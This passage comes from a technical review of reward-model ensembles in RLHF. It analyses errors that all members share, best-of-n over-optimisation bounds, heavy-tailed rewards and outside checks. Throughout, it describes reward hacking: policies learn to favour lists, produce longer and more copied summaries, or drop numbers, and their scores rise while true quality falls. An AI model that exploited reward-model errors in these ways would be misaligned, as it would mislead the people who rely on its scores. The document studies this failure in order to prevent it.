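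In reinforcement learning, policies also need to be compared at equal KL divergence from the initial policy. A cautious rule's penalty removes some of the reward for moving away from the initial policy, so at the same β a policy trained with that rule may stay closer to it. The policy could then avoid over-optimisation only because it optimised less. Plotting quality against KL divergence for several values of β separates this effect from any other benefit of the rule. Best-of-n largely avoids the problem because n is the same for every rule.

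The ensemble members' scores also need a common zero for each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues ensured this during training, but Coste and colleagues describe no such step. Differences between the members' zeros may therefore have made their cautious rules less effective, though those rules still did well.

Finally, a test needs several separately trained ensembles as well as many prompts. In their main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues repeated the policy training three times but used the same five reward models each time, so the results are weak evidence of how another five would have behaved. By a rough estimate from the interval they report, Afrin and Shihab would have needed about 2,100 test problems instead of 120 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point between two rules.

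## Errors that every reward model shares

Every rule fails when all the reward models make the same error, because there is no disagreement to use. Suppose a response is bad but all five models in the ensemble score it 3. Averaging and maxmin both give it 3. A variance penalty subtracts nothing because the variance is zero, and the smooth rule gives −(1/α) log exp(−3α), which is 3 for every α and every set of weights.

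The problem also arises when errors overlap only partly. If all members overrate response y by a shared amount h(y), on top of their separate mistakes, every rule's value for y rises by exactly h(y). Under the exponential form, adding a constant to every member's score raises the value by that constant. This was an advantage when the constant was an arbitrary zero point, but h(y) differs between responses, so the shared error can change the ranking.

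### Habits that whole ensembles rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such errors in policies trained on the mean of five separately pretrained reward models. They compared the policies' outputs with the preference data and found several habits that ensembling had not prevented:

- In dialogue, about half of the answers took the form of a list. In the preference data the figure was about 8 per cent, for preferred and rejected responses alike.
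- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. They also copied more, and the longest sequence of characters they had in common with the post doubled too.
- On a third task, which rewarded news summaries for being consistent with the article, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary with fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong.

The preference data only partly explain these errors. Annotators preferred slightly longer summaries, and training greatly exaggerated that preference. But lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so counting them would not have revealed a preference for lists.

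Policies trained on single members developed the same habits, although only three of the five members led to lists about half the time. A more cautious rule might therefore have reduced the lists somewhat, but Eisenstein and colleagues show these results only for the mean. They suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

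### Splitting the error in two

Afrin and Shihab work out how much of the error an ensemble can reveal. After removing each member's constant offset for the prompt, they write its score as

R_i(y) = r*(y) + e_i(y)

The errors e_i average zero over the candidate responses. Suppose each has variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. Let ē be the error of the ensemble mean, and let D be the variance of the K scores around their mean. The true reward r* appears in every score, so it cancels out of D, and any error common to all members cancels with it. This gives

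Var(ē) = σ² · (1/K + ρ(K − 1)/K)

E[D] = σ² · (1 − ρ)(K − 1)/K

The two quantities add up to σ². The first is the error that remains after averaging, and the second is the disagreement the developer sees.

With five members, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the mean's error variance is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and the expected disagreement is 0.4. These numbers arise, for example, when each member's error is the sum of a common error and a separate error, each with variance 0.5. Averaging cuts the separate part to 0.1 and leaves the common part at 0.5.

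By the earlier formula for effective size, K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), these five members are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent ones. The effective size approaches 1/ρ, which is 2 here, as the ensemble grows, so even a thousand members with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

In this example the developer can measure the 0.4 but not the 0.6. If the common error had zero variance, the mean's error variance would be 0.1. If the common error had a variance of 4, the mean's error variance would be 4.1. The expected disagreement would be 0.4 in both cases.

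Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot separate true reward from an error that every ensemble member shares. Adding any function h(y) that averages zero over the candidates to the true reward, and subtracting it from every member's error, leaves all the scores unchanged. Five scores of 3 therefore fit a response worth 3 that every member scored correctly just as well as a response worth −1 that every member overrated by 4. The developer needs either an outside measure of quality or an assumption about how the errors arise. CARE, one of the methods Afrin and Shihab compare, relies on such an assumption and models quality and shared influences as separate hidden variables.

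Noise in an outside measure looks like shared error. Suppose five members have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the developer measures those errors against a stronger judge whose noise also has a variance of 1. The judge's noise enters all five measured errors, so each appears to have a variance of 2 and each pair a correlation of 0.5. The effective size then appears to be 1.7 when it is really 5. Afrin and Shihab estimated an effective size of about 1.5 for panels of four, but they measured quality with a held-out reward model, so the true figure may be higher.

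Two outside measures with unrelated noise would solve this. The developer would compute the members' errors against each measure and take the covariance between the two sets of errors, where the noise cancels on average. But good pairs of measures are hard to find. The two held-out judges that Afrin and Shihab compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

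### How selection amplifies the remaining error

Best-of-n picks the response with the highest mean score, which favours responses with a large ē. Afrin and Shihab bound the effect by assuming that ē has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. The exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of all n errors, so for any t > 0

E[max ē] ≤ (log n)/t + t·v/2

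The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log n / v), where it equals √(2v log n). Apart from constant offsets, the winner's mean score overstates its quality by at most this much on average. The winner also falls short of the best candidate by at most twice this amount on average. For errors with unit variance, the bound on overstatement is:

| Ensemble | Error variance of the mean | Bound, n = 64 | Bound, n = 12,500 |
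|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1.0 | 2.88 | 4.34 |
| Five members, correlation 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.23 | 3.36 |
| Unlimited members, correlation 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.04 | 3.07 |
| Five independent members | 0.2 | 1.29 | 1.94 |

Making the search about 200 times larger raises the bound by only half. The bound is also loose. In simulations with normal errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56 per cent of its bound, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12 per cent.

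Afrin and Shihab found, with real reward models and 32 candidates from one small generator, that a panel of four models overstated the winner's score by 0.80, compared with 1.19 for a single model. The loss of quality fell only from 1.80 to 1.62. An ensemble can therefore make the winning score much more accurate without choosing a much better response.

The slow growth depends on drawing candidates from a distribution on which the errors stay well behaved. Reinforcement learning keeps changing that distribution in response to earlier scores. The proof extends to this adaptive search only if the errors remain well behaved given everything the search has already found, and over-optimisation makes that doubtful.

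### What remains of the choice between smooth and maxmin

A shared error weakens the guarantees of both rules equally. If at least one member overrates a response by no more than h, the minimum is at most r* + h. If members with a combined weight of m overrate it by no more than h, the smooth rule's certainty equivalent satisfies

c ≤ r* + h + (1/α) log(1/m)

The rules also tend to choose the same response as shared error comes to dominate. With five members and a correlation of 0.9, the expected disagreement is only 0.08. If the errors are normally distributed, the minimum is on average about 0.37 below the mean, and the smooth value with α = 1 is about 0.04 below it. Both deductions are small compared with the shared error, which has a standard deviation of 0.95.

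Caution can even favour a shared error, because a flaw that every ensemble member misses incurs no penalty. Suppose a good response scores 4, 4, 4, 4 and 2, and a bad one with such a flaw scores 3 from every member. Averaging picks the good response, 3.6 to 3, but maxmin picks the bad one, 3 to 2. The smooth rule picks the good one as long as α is below ln 4, about 1.39. This is a reason to prefer mild caution to maxmin when the whole ensemble misses some flaws.

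Disagreement still helps detect mistakes that differ between members, such as those caused by noisy labels. It can also show that training has gone too far. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models' rankings of a policy's summaries diverged as reinforcement learning went on, especially with a weak KL penalty and separately pretrained models. A developer could respond by stopping earlier or collecting new comparisons. However, Gleave and Irving found that using disagreement to choose which comparisons to collect did no better than choosing at random.

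### Heavy-tailed errors

The search bound assumed that huge errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the case where they are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. The paper proves that if the starting policy's learned scores are heavy-tailed, some other policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

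Suppose scores exceed t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. If one per cent of a policy's responses score over 1,000, its average score rises by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If one in 100,000 score over a million, the average rises by the same amount at a divergence of 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where scores exceed t with probability exp(−t), the first shift would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

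If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy very close to its starting point has almost the same true reward as before. The learned score can therefore rise sharply while quality barely changes, and a KL penalty does not prevent this. Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find such policies, since other policies also score well.

The reward models tested mostly looked light-tailed. Scores from a 7-billion-parameter model on 16,000 ordinary generated responses were roughly normal. A search for adversarial text found a response scoring only 1.9 points above average. A policy that gave this response one per cent of the time would move 13 nats from the original policy and raise its average score by 0.02 points. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text.

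Over-optimisation can occur even when a reward model's error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. They attribute the over-optimisation that still occurs with real reward models to dependence between the error and the true reward. In their example, the true reward is standard normal. The error has a variance of 4 for middling responses, whose true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The score is correct on average at every level of true reward, but the highest scores go to middling responses with large positive errors.

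Heavy tails are a reason to prefer either cautious rule to averaging if the members' errors are independent. When one of five members overrates a response by 5,000 points, the mean rises by 1,000. The minimum rises that far only if all five members greatly overrate the same response, and the smooth value is never more than (log 5)/α above the minimum. The rules lose this protection when applied to each member's average score for a policy instead of to individual responses. A policy can then raise all five averages by occasionally giving five different responses, each greatly overrated by a different member.

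Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence. For an order s above 1, this is

(1/(s − 1)) · log E[(π(y)/π₀(y))^s]

with the average taken over the reference policy's responses. Large probability ratios count for more than they do in KL divergence, which is the limit as s approaches 1. When s = 2 and the developer caps the divergence, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by an amount proportional to its score above some threshold. A response 10 points above the threshold gets 10 times the multiplier of one that is 1 point above, whereas a KL penalty with β = 1 would give it about 8,100 times as much.

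To test the idea, Zhang, Li and colleagues made a small reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of 6 to 10 while keeping their signs. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under higher-order Rényi penalties, the two scores tracked each other more closely. The heavy tails were artificial. The theorem also limits only how far the learned score can rise, so it does not guarantee better responses. Capping the learned score is simpler and also rules out the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe, but it removes any incentive for real gains above the cap.

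### Reward models from different families

Models from different developers can make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge the logical relation between pairs of sentences. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time.

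Better ways of combining the panel's votes, even those with access to the correct answers, closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 annotators as correct and deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why variety helps so little. If two models each accept a fraction p of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

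p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

If two models each accept a false claim with probability p = 0.2, and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.36, both accept it 9.8 per cent of the time. Cutting ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2 per cent, while cutting p to 0.15 lowers it to 6.8 per cent. When Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the internal activations of 15 models, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another way of reading the activations it rose slightly. Choosing a more accurate model may therefore reduce shared errors more than choosing a less correlated one.

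These tests did not involve optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, trained a model on the average verdict of four evaluators from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy on school maths problems improved at first, then declined while the average verdict kept rising. Using different model families seems to reduce the problem without removing it, as did the separate pretraining runs of Eisenstein and colleagues.

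### Uncertainty that grows with distance

Eisenstein and colleagues recommend measures of uncertainty that grow as responses move away from the preference data. With a Bayesian last layer, for example, doubling the value of a feature that never varied in the comparisons quadruples the variance of the reward, even if every plausible reward model would extrapolate in the same direction. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the same principle to best-of-n by subtracting a learned penalty that should be small for typical responses and large for atypical ones. The penalty must also stay small for responses that are atypical because they are exceptionally good.

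In the experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, policies trained with a larger β produced responses closer to the reward models' training data, yet the reward models' scores for those responses differed more. With only three values of β, this is weak evidence that distance and disagreement can move in opposite directions, but it is a reason to measure both.

Measuring distance from the preference data would probably catch a summary twice the usual length more easily than a list. About one answer in twelve in the data was already a list, so a single list is not far from the data. The policy changed how often it used lists. A developer can detect that by comparing how often features appear across the policy's answers and in the data, but must know which features to count.

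*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) changes the reward model's training objective and adds its own regulariser to reinforcement learning. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting policies won more often than they lost against policies trained on an ensemble's mean or minimum. This is encouraging, but the comparison would not detect any preference that GPT-4 shares with the reward models.

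### Checks from outside the ensemble

A program that checks answers, or a person who judges them afresh, can supply information that the reward models' scores lack. If the program checks everything that matters, it can replace the reward models. Otherwise, developers can adapt the earlier test of the weights, which compares the ensemble's predictions with new human judgements. If people prefer the policy's responses much less often than the ensemble predicted, even where all its members agree, the members share an error.

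Proving that the shared error is small takes far more data than detecting a large one. Afrin and Shihab derived a certificate that bounds the variance of the ensemble's error. It uses two outside measures, one of which is exact answers to maths problems. With 80 problems, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical estimated variance was 0.017. Reducing the allowance to that size would take roughly 100,000 pairs of responses.

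Known logical relations between claims can expose some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. On three datasets, between 8 and 37 per cent of the claims that both models accepted were false. Using only the contradictions, the check established lower bounds of 2 to 11 per cent. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

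They also trained a detector to find false claims among those both models accepted. Given one shared error and one correct verdict, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82 per cent of the time on familiar datasets, but only about 65 per cent on new ones. Outside labels therefore need to cover the kind of responses the policy currently produces.

### Limiting optimisation

Optimising less reduces the damage from a shared error even if nobody has identified the error. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, cutting n from 12,500 to 64 lowers the bound on overstatement by a third. Keeping n at 12,500 and expanding the ensemble from five members to infinitely many lowers it by only 9 per cent. The exponential formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues implies the same for training. When every member overrates a response by one point, averaging, maxmin and the smooth rule all multiply the response's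 weight by exp(1/β), and only a larger β reduces that factor.

The KL penalty and early stopping both limited over-optimisation in the gold-model experiments, but they also hold back real improvement. To find the right stopping point, a developer can save policies at several stages of training and have people compare them, without first working out which errors the reward models share.
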